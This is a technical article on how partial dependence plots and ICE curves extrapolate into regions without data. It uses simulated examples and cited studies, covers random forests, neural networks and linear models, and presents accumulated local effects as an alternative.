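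This score can miss interactions in two cases. When the PDP is almost flat, the correlations mean little, and the paper leaves them out. That happens for $X_2$ and $X_3$ in Goldstein and colleagues' first simulation, where the interaction is strongest. The score is also zero if all the curves are straight lines that rise at different rates, because each then correlates perfectly with the PDP. In that case, the spread of the curves' standard deviations reveals the interaction.

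None of these scores shows which other feature is involved in an interaction. The paper also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is reasonable when an engineer chooses a simulation's inputs, but not for Titanic passengers, whose fares depended on their class.

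## Simulated data with an empty corner

Nobody can say what the Titanic forest should predict for a five-year-old titled "Mr", because the data contain no such passenger. Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation with a gap of this kind, in which the rule behind the data is known:

$$Y = 10X_1^2 + \mathbb{1}(X_2 \ge 0) + \varepsilon.$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both features range from −1 to 1, but they are never both positive. On average, a third of the observations have two negative values, a third have only $X_1$ positive, and a third only $X_2$ positive. Goldstein and colleagues drew 1,000 observations and trained a random forest on them. The forest predicts a number rather than a class, but the same problem arises with predicted probabilities.

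For cases with negative $X_2$, the data include both negative and positive values of $X_1$, and the ICE curves for $X_1$ are parabolas. For cases with positive $X_2$, the data include only negative values of $X_1$. The ICE curves for these cases still rise to the right of 0, roughly in proportion to $X_1^2$, although the forest had no training cases there.

### How the trees fill the corner

A decision tree cuts the feature space into rectangles, one for each leaf, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the leaf. Every point in the empty corner belongs to some leaf, and that leaf must also extend to an area with data because its prediction is an average of training cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* that, in an empty corner, each tree in a forest uses the average from one of the neighbouring areas.

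Two trees can give very different predictions for an invented case with $X_1 = 0.9$ and $X_2 = 0.5$, where the rule itself gives 9.1. Suppose one tree puts all cases with $X_1$ above 0.85 into a single leaf. The leaf holds about 50 training cases, all with negative $X_2$, and their average outcome is about 8.6. The tree predicts this value for the invented case, which continues the parabola. Suppose another tree splits first on $X_2$ at 0. Its branch for positive $X_2$ contains only cases with negative $X_1$, and the rightmost leaf might hold the 33 or so cases with $X_1$ above −0.1. Their average outcome is about 1.0, and the tree predicts this value all the way to $X_1 = 1$, which produces a flat line.

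The forest averages its trees, so the height of the rise depends on how many trees of each kind it has. Random forests usually choose each split from a random subset of the features. With two features, the subset can be a single feature, so some trees split on $X_2$ early even though $X_1$ explains far more of the outcome. Changing the subset size could therefore change the curves in the corner even if it hardly affected the predictions for real cases.

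The rise happens to be roughly right here, because the rule is also $10X_1^2 + 1$ in the corner, but we can't confirm this from the data. If the rule had an extra term, $-20X_1X_2$, that applied only when both features were positive, the 1,000 observations, the forest and the curves would all be the same, but the true outcome for the invented case would be 0.1 instead of 9.1.

To fill the corner from the data, an analyst has to assume something about the rule. If it is additive, the other three quadrants determine the answer:

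$$f(0.9, 0.5) = f(0.9, -0.5) + f(-0.5, 0.5) - f(-0.5, -0.5) = 8.1 + 3.5 - 2.5 = 9.1.$$

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study a harder version of the problem. Each training case has only one active feature, such as a single drug, and the model must predict the effect of combinations. They call this task straightforward for additive models, but to allow interactions, they have to restrict the form those interactions take. Each interaction is a curve applied to a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and the total of these terms must always rise or always fall as the noise increases. A random forest makes no such assumption, so nothing guarantees that its predictions in the empty corner are accurate.

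### How much of the PDP rests on the corner

Write $\bar f_-(x_1)$ for the average prediction over the cases with negative $X_2$, and $\bar f_+(x_1)$ for the average over the cases with positive $X_2$. The PDP is then

$$\mathrm{PD}(x_1) = \tfrac{2}{3}\bar f_-(x_1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\bar f_+(x_1).$$

For any positive $x_1$, the second term averages only predictions in the empty corner, so those predictions get a third of the weight in the PDP. Suppose the forest correctly predicts 8.1 at $x_1 = 0.9$ for the cases with negative $X_2$. The PDP there would be 8.3 if all the trees treated the corner like the first tree above, and 5.7 if they all treated it like the second. For negative $x_1$, the PDP uses no predictions from the corner.

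An ICE plot with 1,000 curves, each evaluated at all 1,000 observed values, contains a million predictions. About 111,000 of them lie in the corner.

A classifier's predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if a share $s$ of the PDP's weight falls where there are no data, the predictions there can move the PDP by at most $s$. With $s$ at one third, an average probability of 0.3 could become 0.6 even if the predictions for realistic cases stayed the same.

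### Why marks on the axis miss the gap

In many plots, tick marks along the horizontal axis show where the data lie. r-universe's guide to the pdp package suggests marking the minimum, the maximum and the deciles, to keep readers from interpreting the plot where data are sparse. This works when the data are sparse over part of a single feature's range. In the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, predicted bike rentals fall as wind speed rises but level off between 25 and 35 km/h. The model had few training data at those speeds, so the flat stretch is weak evidence that stronger wind makes no difference to cyclists.

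In the simulation, the decile marks for $X_1$ are at about −0.85, −0.70, −0.55, −0.40, −0.25, −0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. Three of the nine marks are above 0, and about 333 cases have a positive $X_1$. The marks for $X_2$ look the same. If the features were independent, about 111 cases would have positive values for both. No cases do, but this can't be seen from the marks because each set describes only one feature.

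The correlation between the features is −0.36, which is little indication that a quarter of the square is empty. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* gives a more extreme example, in which two highly dependent features have a correlation close to zero, and recommends using at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence.

### Sparse, rare and impossible

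A prediction can be unrealistic because the feature value lies outside the observed range. Most plots avoid this by keeping the grid within the range, but the range can contain gaps. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* points out that an evenly spaced grid puts many values between the bulk of the data and the outliers. If most incomes are below 100,000 and one is 5 million, nearly all the points in a 100-point grid are incomes that nobody has. Using quantiles or randomly chosen observed values as the grid avoids this problem, but it can still produce combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data.

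Some feature combinations are merely rare. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, trained a random forest to predict heart disease from 13 features of 270 patients, using 80% of the patients for training and the rest for the plots. One feature is a patient's maximum heart rate in a stress test, which tends to be lower in older patients. At age 70, the PDP therefore includes invented patients with heart rates that no 70-year-old could realistically reach. A high maximum rate is a sign of fitness, so these invented patients may lower the predicted risk at 70.

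The same PDP also shows predicted risk falling between ages 30 and 43, although young people should have the lowest risk. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the small number of patients under 40 and to how the study selected patients, since the younger ones had more heart disease than young people in general. No check for extrapolation would detect the selection problem, because those patients are in the data.

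Other combinations are impossible. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status among the cases to measure its importance produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. A PDP for employment status has a similar flaw if the data include children, because its average for "retired" includes predictions for children whose status has been set to "retired".

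More data could show whether the forest is right about a rare patient, but not about a retired child, who has no real outcome, so it is sensible to leave impossible cases like that out of the average. An analyst often can't tell from the data alone whether a missing combination is rare or impossible. A combination absent from 1,000 randomly chosen cases could still make up about 0.3% of the population, so deciding whether it can occur at all takes knowledge of the subject.

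### Finding the gap

Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's real value with a dot on its ICE curve and use the dots to look for extrapolation. In the simulation, the curves for positive $X_2$ have no dots to the right of 0. This would not be visible in a plot of all the curves in one colour, because the other cases have many dots on that side. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the sign of $X_2$ and also drew the two groups separately. With many features, an analyst has to guess which one to colour by.

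Each curve has only one dot, so a stretch without a dot is a warning only if similar cases have no dots there either. The low-alcohol wines' curves turn up at high pH, where the plot shows no dots for similar wines, but Goldstein and colleagues plotted only a fraction of the 5,000 wines. When a plot leaves out cases, an analyst should also search the full table before concluding that a region is empty.

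A scatterplot of $X_1$ against $X_2$ shows the empty corner at once. Checking the heart data this way would take 78 plots, one for each pair of features. Even all 78 plots can miss a gap that involves three features. Suppose each of three features is positive half the time, and in every case either none or exactly two of them are positive. Every pair then fills all four quadrants evenly, and every correlation can be zero, but half of the eight possible combinations of signs never occur. Half of the weight of each PDP would fall on these missing combinations.

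The R package *fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) can also automatically drop any invented case with a feature value outside that feature's observed range. In a model of daily bike rentals, raising the temperature by 5 °C pushed 48 of 731 days out of range. In the simulation, this check would drop nothing, because every point in the corner has an $X_1$ and an $X_2$ within the observed ranges.

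The pdp package has a stricter option for plots of two features, which limits the grid to the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points. In the simulated data, the edge of the hull crosses the empty corner diagonally from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so half of the corner stays in the plot.

Löwe and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by making only small changes to each case. If every case's $X_1$ rises by 0.1, only about 33 of the 1,000 cases move into the corner. However, small changes cannot show what happens across the whole range of a feature. A feature with categories, such as rain or no rain, may not allow a small change.

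### Judging each value against the other features

Hooker and Mentch draw each ICE curve as a solid line only where the feature's value is plausible given the case's other features. In the simulation, the curves for positive $X_2$ would be solid up to 0 and dotted or faint beyond it, so the reader can see which part to distrust. But they knew which values were plausible because they had generated the data. With real data, an analyst must estimate how the feature is distributed for every combination of the other features.

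Hooker and Mentch warn that repairing the PDP by averaging only the solid parts can be strongly misleading. Under the simulation's rule, the average to the left of 0 includes all the cases and equals $10x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}$, while the average to the right includes only those with negative $X_2$ and equals $10x_1^2$. The repaired PDP would drop by $\tfrac{1}{3}$ at 0 because of $X_2$, although no case's true curve drops there.

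They describe a sounder method, which Hooker proposed in 2007. It looks for a function $g$ of the chosen feature and a function $h$ of all the others that together come as close as possible to the model where the data lie, by minimising

$$\int \left(f(x, z) - g(x) - h(z)\right)^2 p(x, z)\, dx\, dz,$$

where $p(x, z)$ is the joint density of the features. The density is zero in the empty corner, so the forest's predictions there have no influence, and $g$ replaces the PDP.

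This requires estimating the density, which is easy for two features but hard for many. Cutting each of the 13 features in the heart data in half would give 8,192 cells for 270 patients. At least 7,922 cells would be empty, and most of those would give no information about which patients can exist. Hooker and Mentch expect density estimates to be inaccurate with many features.

A classifier can sometimes replace the density estimate. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) describes training a classifier to tell real table rows from artificial ones, then drawing its PDPs and ICE curves. Where the predicted probability that a row is real is well below 0.5, the artificial rows contain unrealistic values.

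The empty corner shows why the ICE curves are needed here too. Suppose an analyst makes artificial rows by shuffling $X_1$ among the 1,000 cases, then trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and shuffled rows. An ideal classifier would give these probabilities of being real:

| | $X_1$ negative | $X_1$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with negative $X_2$ | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Cases with positive $X_2$ | 0.60 | 0.00 |
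| Average (PDP) | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The PDP falls only slightly, while the curves for positive $X_2$ drop to zero at the edge of the corner. A real classifier trained on many features and few cases would be less exact and could miss a small gap.

### When even small changes are unrealistic

Some features are so closely linked that changing one alone rarely gives a realistic case. Astronomers estimate which gases a distant planet's atmosphere contains from its spectrum, which records how much starlight the planet blocks at each wavelength. Each measured wavelength is a feature. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026), in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, note that a very high value at 4.3 micrometres occurs only when carbon dioxide dominates the atmosphere. The values at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres are then high too. An ICE curve for 4.3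 micrometres leaves those neighbouring values unchanged, so it includes predictions for spectra that no atmosphere could produce.

Clarke and colleagues compared changing a single wavelength with a smooth change that also moves the neighbouring wavelengths, by less the further away they are. They tried both on a program that searches for the simulated atmosphere whose spectrum best fits the input. The changes were at most twice the standard deviation of the measurement noise. On average, the best-fitting spectrum reproduced 76% of a smooth change but only 33% of a single-wavelength change. At 16 of the 18 wavelengths, the estimated amount of water also moved up and down as the single-wavelength change grew.

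Clarke and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell simulated spectra from random noise, and it placed the smoothly changed spectra closer to the original than it placed the others. They offer this only as an illustration. A physically impossible spectrum can still look quite unlike noise.

A drawback of the smooth change is that the resulting curve describes a stretch of the spectrum instead of one feature. The change is also only partly realistic, because many gases absorb light in several separate bands and the method moves only one of them.

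## Two correlated features: how forests and neural networks err outside the data

In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, a quarter of the square was empty. Correlated features leave more ordinary gaps. Tall people are usually heavier than short people, so a data set will contain few people who are very tall and very light. Hooker and Mentch studied what models predict in such gaps, using two correlated features, only one of which affects the outcome. Their preprint is from 2019, and a later version, written with Zhou, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

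The rule is

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon.$$

Both features are uniform between 0 and 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. $X_2$ has no effect on the response. Hooker and Mentch trained each model on 200 points and repeated the simulation 100 times. The models were random forests and neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units.

The points lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A model that had learned the rule would have flat ICE curves for $X_2$. But drawing the curve for a case with both features at 0.9 involves lowering $X_2$ to 0.1 while keeping $X_1$ at 0.9. Among real cases with $X_1 = 0.9$, fewer than one in ten million would have an $X_2$ that low.

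### Forests give the irrelevant feature an effect

In each tree, the leaf that covers (0.9, 0.1) has to extend to the data on the diagonal, as in the empty corner. If it extends upwards, it includes cases with both features near 0.9, and the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. If it extends to the left, it includes cases with both features near 0.1, and the tree predicts about 0.1. Trees of the second kind have split on $X_2$, which does little harm on the training cases because a low $X_2$ goes with a low outcome almost as reliably as a low $X_1$ does.

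If a share $w$ of the trees reach to the left, the forest predicts

$$0.9(1 - w) + 0.1w = 0.9 - 0.8w.$$

With an illustrative value of $w = 1/4$, the prediction is 0.7. The ICE curve for $X_2$ rises from 0.7 to 0.9 as $X_2$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9. In the opposite corner, at (0.1, 0.9), the forest predicts 0.3 instead of 0.1, so the curve for a case with a low $X_1$ rises too. The PDP for $X_2$ slopes upward, and the PDP for $X_1$ is flatter than it should be.

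Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in the average of their 100 forests. The predictions depended almost entirely on $X_1$ where there were data, but on both features outside that region. Averaging over 100 forests removes most of the random variation, so the slope for $X_2$ outside the data is a systematic error that refitting won't remove.

### Neural networks disagree with one another

The networks' ICE curves also followed the rule reasonably well near the data, but in the corners the standard deviation between the 100 networks rose sharply. Training penalises a network only for errors at the training points, and very different functions can fit those points about equally well. For example, the functions $X_1$, $X_2$ and $2X_1 - X_2$ are identical wherever the two features are equal, but at (0.9, 0.1) they give 0.9, 0.1 and 1.7. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the networks behave like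 high-degree polynomials, which swing widely outside the range of the data.

An analyst can detect this problem by refitting the network several times and comparing the curves. This check is less useful for forests, because they share the error and their curves will look alike. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) proposes averaging the PDPs of many models with nearly the same accuracy and drawing a confidence band around the average. In its example on the energy efficiency of buildings, 90% of the best model's curve for surface area lay inside a narrow band. Such agreement is reassuring if the models extrapolate in different ways, but a set of forests could all produce a slope like the one for $X_2$.

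Later work suggests that neural networks do not always extrapolate erratically. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) argues that training by gradient descent limits what a network can do outside its data, even though a large network could in principle do almost anything there. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. A network that did this at (0.9, 0.1) would predict about 0.5, and its ICE curve for $X_2$ would rise from about 0.5 to 0.9. Refits would then agree with each other, but the plot would still show an effect that $X_2$ does not have.

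Most models give no warning when they extrapolate. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes ordinary trees' extrapolations as flat and linear models' as overconfident. It proposes a tree whose uncertainty estimate grows with the distance between a new case and the training cases in its leaf. With such a model, an ICE plot could show wider bands in the corners.

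### Linear models and the two conditions

Hooker and Mentch prove that the plots of a linear model do not have this problem. For a model fitted by least squares, with coefficients $\hat\beta_0, \dots, \hat\beta_p$, the ICE curve of case $i$ for feature $j$ is

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \Big(\hat\beta_0 + \sum_{k \ne j} \hat\beta_k x_{ik}\Big) + \hat\beta_j x.$$

The part in brackets does not change with $x$, so every ICE curve has slope $\hat\beta_j$, and so does the PDP. The correlation between the features does not appear in the formula, but it does make the coefficients less certain. With 200 points and this much noise, the standard error of the coefficient for $X_2$ is about 0.03, compared with about 0.01 for independent features. An error of 0.03 is still far too small to produce a slope like the forest's.

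A linear model also extrapolates into the corners, but its predictions there are correct in this case because the rule is linear. If the rule contained an interaction, the plot would still show the model's coefficient correctly, but that coefficient would describe the rule poorly in the corners.

These errors therefore require both dependent features and a flexible model. A second simulation, with ten features and 2,000 observations, supports this. Hooker and Mentch ranked the features by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values among the cases reduces a model's accuracy. Like a PDP, shuffling produces invented cases. When all the features were independent, forests, networks and linear models ranked them in the same order. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked these two above three other features that also had a coefficient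 of 1, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order.

More data reduced this error but removed it only when the correlation was weak. In another version, $X_1$ and $X_2$ had smaller coefficients than those three features and should have ranked below them. At high correlations, their rank fell as the number of observations grew but was still too high at 5,000.

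The same difference between models appears in the curves themselves. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, simulated the rule

$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^2 + X_1X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where both features are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true PDP for $X_1$ is a straight line with slope 1. For tuned boosted trees and 1,250 cases, the estimated PDP had a mean squared error of 0.30 on held-out data. With 10,000 cases it was still 0.18. A generalized additive model with terms for pairs of features had errors of 0.009 and 0.002.

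Almost all of the boosted trees' error was bias. Extrapolation is a likely cause, though Heiß and colleagues do not single it out. At (2, −2) the rule gives 0, but the nearest cases the trees had to learn from lie around (2, 2), where it gives 8, and (−2, −2), where it gives 4. The additive model has a further advantage because its terms can represent this particular rule exactly. The boosted trees' errors were much smaller with accumulated local effects, which stay close to the data.

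### Why averaging the supported parts does not help

When features are correlated, averaging only the parts of the ICE curves where the feature's value is plausible for the case gives the PDP a false slope, even though it leaves out the errors, which lie outside the data. The same method produced a false drop in the PDP in the empty-corner simulation.

Suppose the rule is $Y = X_1 + X_2$, the correlation is still 0.9, and a model has learned the rule perfectly. Every ICE curve for $X_1$ then has slope 1. Hooker and Mentch count a value as plausible if it lies within two standard deviations of its expected value given the other features. At $X_1 = 0.9$, this leaves only the cases with $X_2$ above about 0.68, whose average $X_2$ is 0.83. At $X_1 = 0.1$, the average $X_2$ of the remaining cases is 0.17. The repaired PDP therefore rises from 0.27 to 1.73, although the true increase is 0.8. The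 extra 0.66 is the effect of $X_2$, which the plot wrongly includes in the effect of $X_1$.

The repair can even show an effect that the model doesn't have. Under the original rule, a perfect model ignores $X_2$, yet its repaired PDP for $X_2$ would rise from 0.17 to 0.83, a much worse error than the forest's. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* notes the same flaw in the marginal plot, or M-plot, which averages the predictions at each value over only the cases that actually have that value.

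For importance scores, Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model after shuffling or removing a feature, so that the model doesn't have to extrapolate. In their comparison on hourly bike rentals, temperature was among the more important of 14 features under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining. The low score means that the other features can largely replace temperature in the forest, not that riders ignore it. Retraining also gives only a number, so it cannot replace an effect curve.

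### Rebuilding a model from its plots

How much a set of PDPs loses when features depend on one another is the subject of a study from September 2026. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if the plots describe a model well, someone should be able to reconstruct its predictions from them. The reconstruction looks up a case's value on each curve and adds the results:

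$$g(x) = \bar f + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) - \bar f\right),$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average prediction. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's predictions for unseen cases that $g$ reproduces. A score of 1 is perfect, a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves comes closer to the model in mean squared error than the one built from the PDPs. In that case, 80-year-olds have the same mix of other features as everybody else, so the PDP at 80, which averages over everybody, equals the average prediction for actual 80-year-olds. After subtracting all the PDPs, only interactions remain. These average to zero at every value of every feature, so no one-feature curve can capture any part of them.

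The first step fails when the features are dependent. If a model predicts $X_1X_2$, and both features are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both PDPs are flat and the score is 0. No additive function can do better if the features are independent. But if their correlation is 0.85, the product is usually close to the square of either feature, and a multiple of $X_1^2 + X_2^2$ would reproduce 97% of the variation, even though the PDPs are still flat.

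The study covers 13 real data sets (including the Pima diabetes and white wine data) and 9 synthetic designs. Selbæk and Hammer trained four kinds of model on each, using 20 random splits into training and test data. To test whether the PDPs were the best available curves, they multiplied each one by the coefficient that most improved the fit. If the features are independent, this should not improve the fit at all. The table shows the relative gain in $R^2$ on synthetic data with 2,000 cases and eight equally correlated features.

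| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59.0% | 38.0% |

At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled PDPs scored 0.89 for boosted trees and 0.91 for forests, but only 0.54 for networks and 0.62 for support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the smooth models return values that are too high or too low away from the data, while a tree can only return values it learned from real cases. They did not test this explanation.

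The tree models' good scores don't contradict the errors that Heiß and colleagues measured, because the two studies measure different things. With $w = 1/4$, the forest in Hooker and Mentch's example predicts roughly $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_2$, and its PDPs have slopes of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding the two PDPs together gives the right prediction for every case on the diagonal. The reconstruction would therefore score close to 1, even though the slope of 0.25 is wrong as an account of what affects the outcome.

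On the real data sets, the PDPs scored 0.70 on average. SHAP curves, which average the SHAP values of cases with similar feature values, scored 0.80 and beat the PDPs on 12 of the 13 data sets. The PDPs won on all five synthetic designs with independent features, but by only 0.005 on average. In the example with the product $X_1X_2$ and a correlation of 0.85, SHAP curves would reproduce about 96% of the variation, because the averaging step uses cases that exist. To check whether that step alone explains the advantage on real data, Selbæk and Hammer applied it directly to the models' predictions. The resulting curves did worse than the PDPs, scoring 0.78 against 0.81 when both had fitted coefficients.

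Those figures also cast doubt on Selbæk and Hammer's estimate that using unscaled PDPs lowers $R^2$ by only 1% to 2% for the correlations typical of real data. In their own real data, scaling raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.81, a gain of about 15%.

The average of 0.70 would have been lower if it had included the magic_telescope data set. $R^2$ has no lower limit, and for one model, a support vector machine, the PDP reconstruction was so much worse than predicting the average that it dominated every pooled result. Selbæk and Hammer therefore removed the data set, though they concede that this discards their clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. Reporting medians or separate results for each model would have let them keep it. As published, the averages describe only PDPs that did not fail catastrophically.

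### True to the model or true to the data

One defence of the PDP is that it describes the model correctly even where there are no data. The predictions of Hooker and Mentch's forests change when $X_2$ changes alone, and a flat curve would hide this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* calls such methods true to the model but not to the data. These methods show no effect for a feature the model does not use.

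The review *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual reply, that the model never learned from such combinations and they will probably not occur in use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the question being asked. Extrapolation is a real problem if someone wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data.

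Most of this argument has been about Shapley values, which SHAP calculates. Calculating them requires predictions for a case when only some of its features are known. Interventional Shapley values fill in the unknown features with values from the whole dataset, as a PDP does. Conditional Shapley values use only values that fit the known features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland recommend the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* notes that this assumption is often invalid in clinical practice.

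Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither interventional nor conditional Shapley values are right in general, and give an example favoring each. In the first, a bank rejects a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking gave credit to features that the model barely used, so changing them had little effect.

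This test measures the model's own output, so it favours the method that follows the model. That is the right measure for an applicant facing that model, but it assumes the applicant can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Someone who takes out a smaller loan also changes the monthly payment. If both are features, a curve that varies only one of them describes applications nobody could submit.

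In the second example, from biology, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. A researcher choosing genes for a laboratory test would prefer that ranking. Chen and colleagues also got a better interventional ranking when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features.

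Methods that respect the data also have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features such as waist size. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a forbidden feature through a substitute, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know which features the model uses. People may also trust such explanations too much. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional Shapley values made analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

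The defence of the PDP is strongest when the model will receive unusual inputs. A bank might want to know how its classifier responds to a mistyped income, or to an applicant who manipulates one entry on the form. A hospital might use a model on a population in which two features are less correlated, so that cases fill the corners that were empty in training. The slope in $X_2$ in Hooker and Mentch's forest would then affect real predictions, so finding it beforehand would be useful.

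The reply is stronger when new cases will resemble the training data, or when the reader wants to learn about the outcome. The forest predicts well on the diagonal, and its behaviour at (0.9, 0.1) does not affect its predictions there. A doctor who read the PDP as evidence that $X_2$ matters would be wrong about the patients, even though the plot accurately describes the forest.

Even an accurate description of a model may no longer hold after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once, because a model retrained on similar data may rely mainly on a different one of those features. Retraining can also change the curves in the empty corners. If a company retrains its neural network every month, a PDP that depends on those corners could slope upward one month and downward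 the next, while the predictions for its customers hardly change.

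## A census income classifier: accumulated local effects as an alternative

An effect curve can avoid regions without data if it uses only small changes to real cases. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016; journal version with Zhu, 2020) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which adds up the resulting changes in prediction across a feature's range. The paper's main real-data example is a classifier that uses US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

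### How to calculate ALE

1. Cut the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, predict the outcome at the lower and the upper end of its own interval, leaving its other features as they are.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the curve up or down so that it averages zero over all the cases.

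Let $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_K$ be the ends of the intervals, $n_k$ the number of cases in interval $k$, and $k(x)$ the interval that contains $x$. Before the final shift, the curve is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ALE}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_i \in (b_{k-1},\, b_k]} \left[f(b_k, z_i) - f(b_{k-1}, z_i)\right].$$

In the following invented example, the feature is weekly working hours and the predictions are the log-odds of a high income. The intervals run from 20 to 40 hours and from 40 to 60.

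| | Real hours | Prediction at real hours | At lower end | At upper end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 30 | −2.2 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 30 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Person C | 50 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Person D | 50 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The average difference is 1.0 in the first interval and 0.3 in the second. The curve therefore starts at 0 at 20 hours and rises to 1.0 at 40 hours and 1.3 at 60 hours. To centre it, we assign each person the curve's value at the upper end of their interval, then subtract the average of these values, 1.15, from the curve. The centred values are −1.15, −0.15 and 0.15.

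### Why differences work better than averages

A marginal plot also stays close to real cases, but it averages the predictions themselves. In the example, the average prediction is −1.8 for people who work 30 hours and 0.05 for those who work 50, a rise of 1.85. Between the same points, the ALE curve rises by only 0.65 if straight lines join its values.

The other 1.20 comes from differences between the people other than their working hours. At 40 hours, where the table has a prediction for everyone, the predictions average −0.1 for C and D and −1.3 for A and B. C and D may have more education, for example. The marginal plot includes this gap in the effect of working hours, but the ALE curve leaves it out because ALE compares only predictions for the same person.

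The same thing happens in a formula. If the model is $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, the marginal plot for $x_1$ shows

$$x_1 + E[X_2^2 \mid X_1 = x_1],$$

and the second term changes with $x_1$ whenever the features are correlated. The difference that ALE uses is

$$(b_k + x_2^2) - (b_{k-1} + x_2^2) = b_k - b_{k-1},$$

which does not contain $x_2$. Wright and colleagues describe the method in terms of calculus: taking the slope removes the other features' main effects, and integrating the slope recovers the main effect of the chosen feature.

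The slopes also show how ALE relates to the PDP. For a smooth model,

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PD}(x)}{dx} = E\left[\frac{\partial f(x, Z)}{\partial x}\right], \qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{ALE}(x)}{dx} = E\left[\frac{\partial f(x, Z)}{\partial x} \,\Big|\, X = x\right].$$

The PDP averages the slopes of all the ICE curves at $x$, while ALE averages only the slopes for cases whose real value is near $x$. The two curves have the same shape if the features are independent or if the model is additive in the chosen feature.

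In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation with the empty corner, ALE would follow the parabola on both sides of 0 and would not show the false drop seen in the repaired PDP.

### Two simulations near a diagonal

Apley tested ALE on 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$. The outcome was $Y = X_1 + X_2^2$ without noise, and the model was a single decision tree with 100 leaves. The correct curve is a straight line for $X_1$ and a parabola for $X_2$.

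The ALE curves were close to the true effects of both features. At small values, the PDP for $X_1$ was much too high and the PDP for $X_2$ was too low, because each relied on the tree's predictions for cases with a low value of the plotted feature and a high value of the other, where there were no data. The marginal plots for the two features looked nearly the same, since each combined the effects of both.

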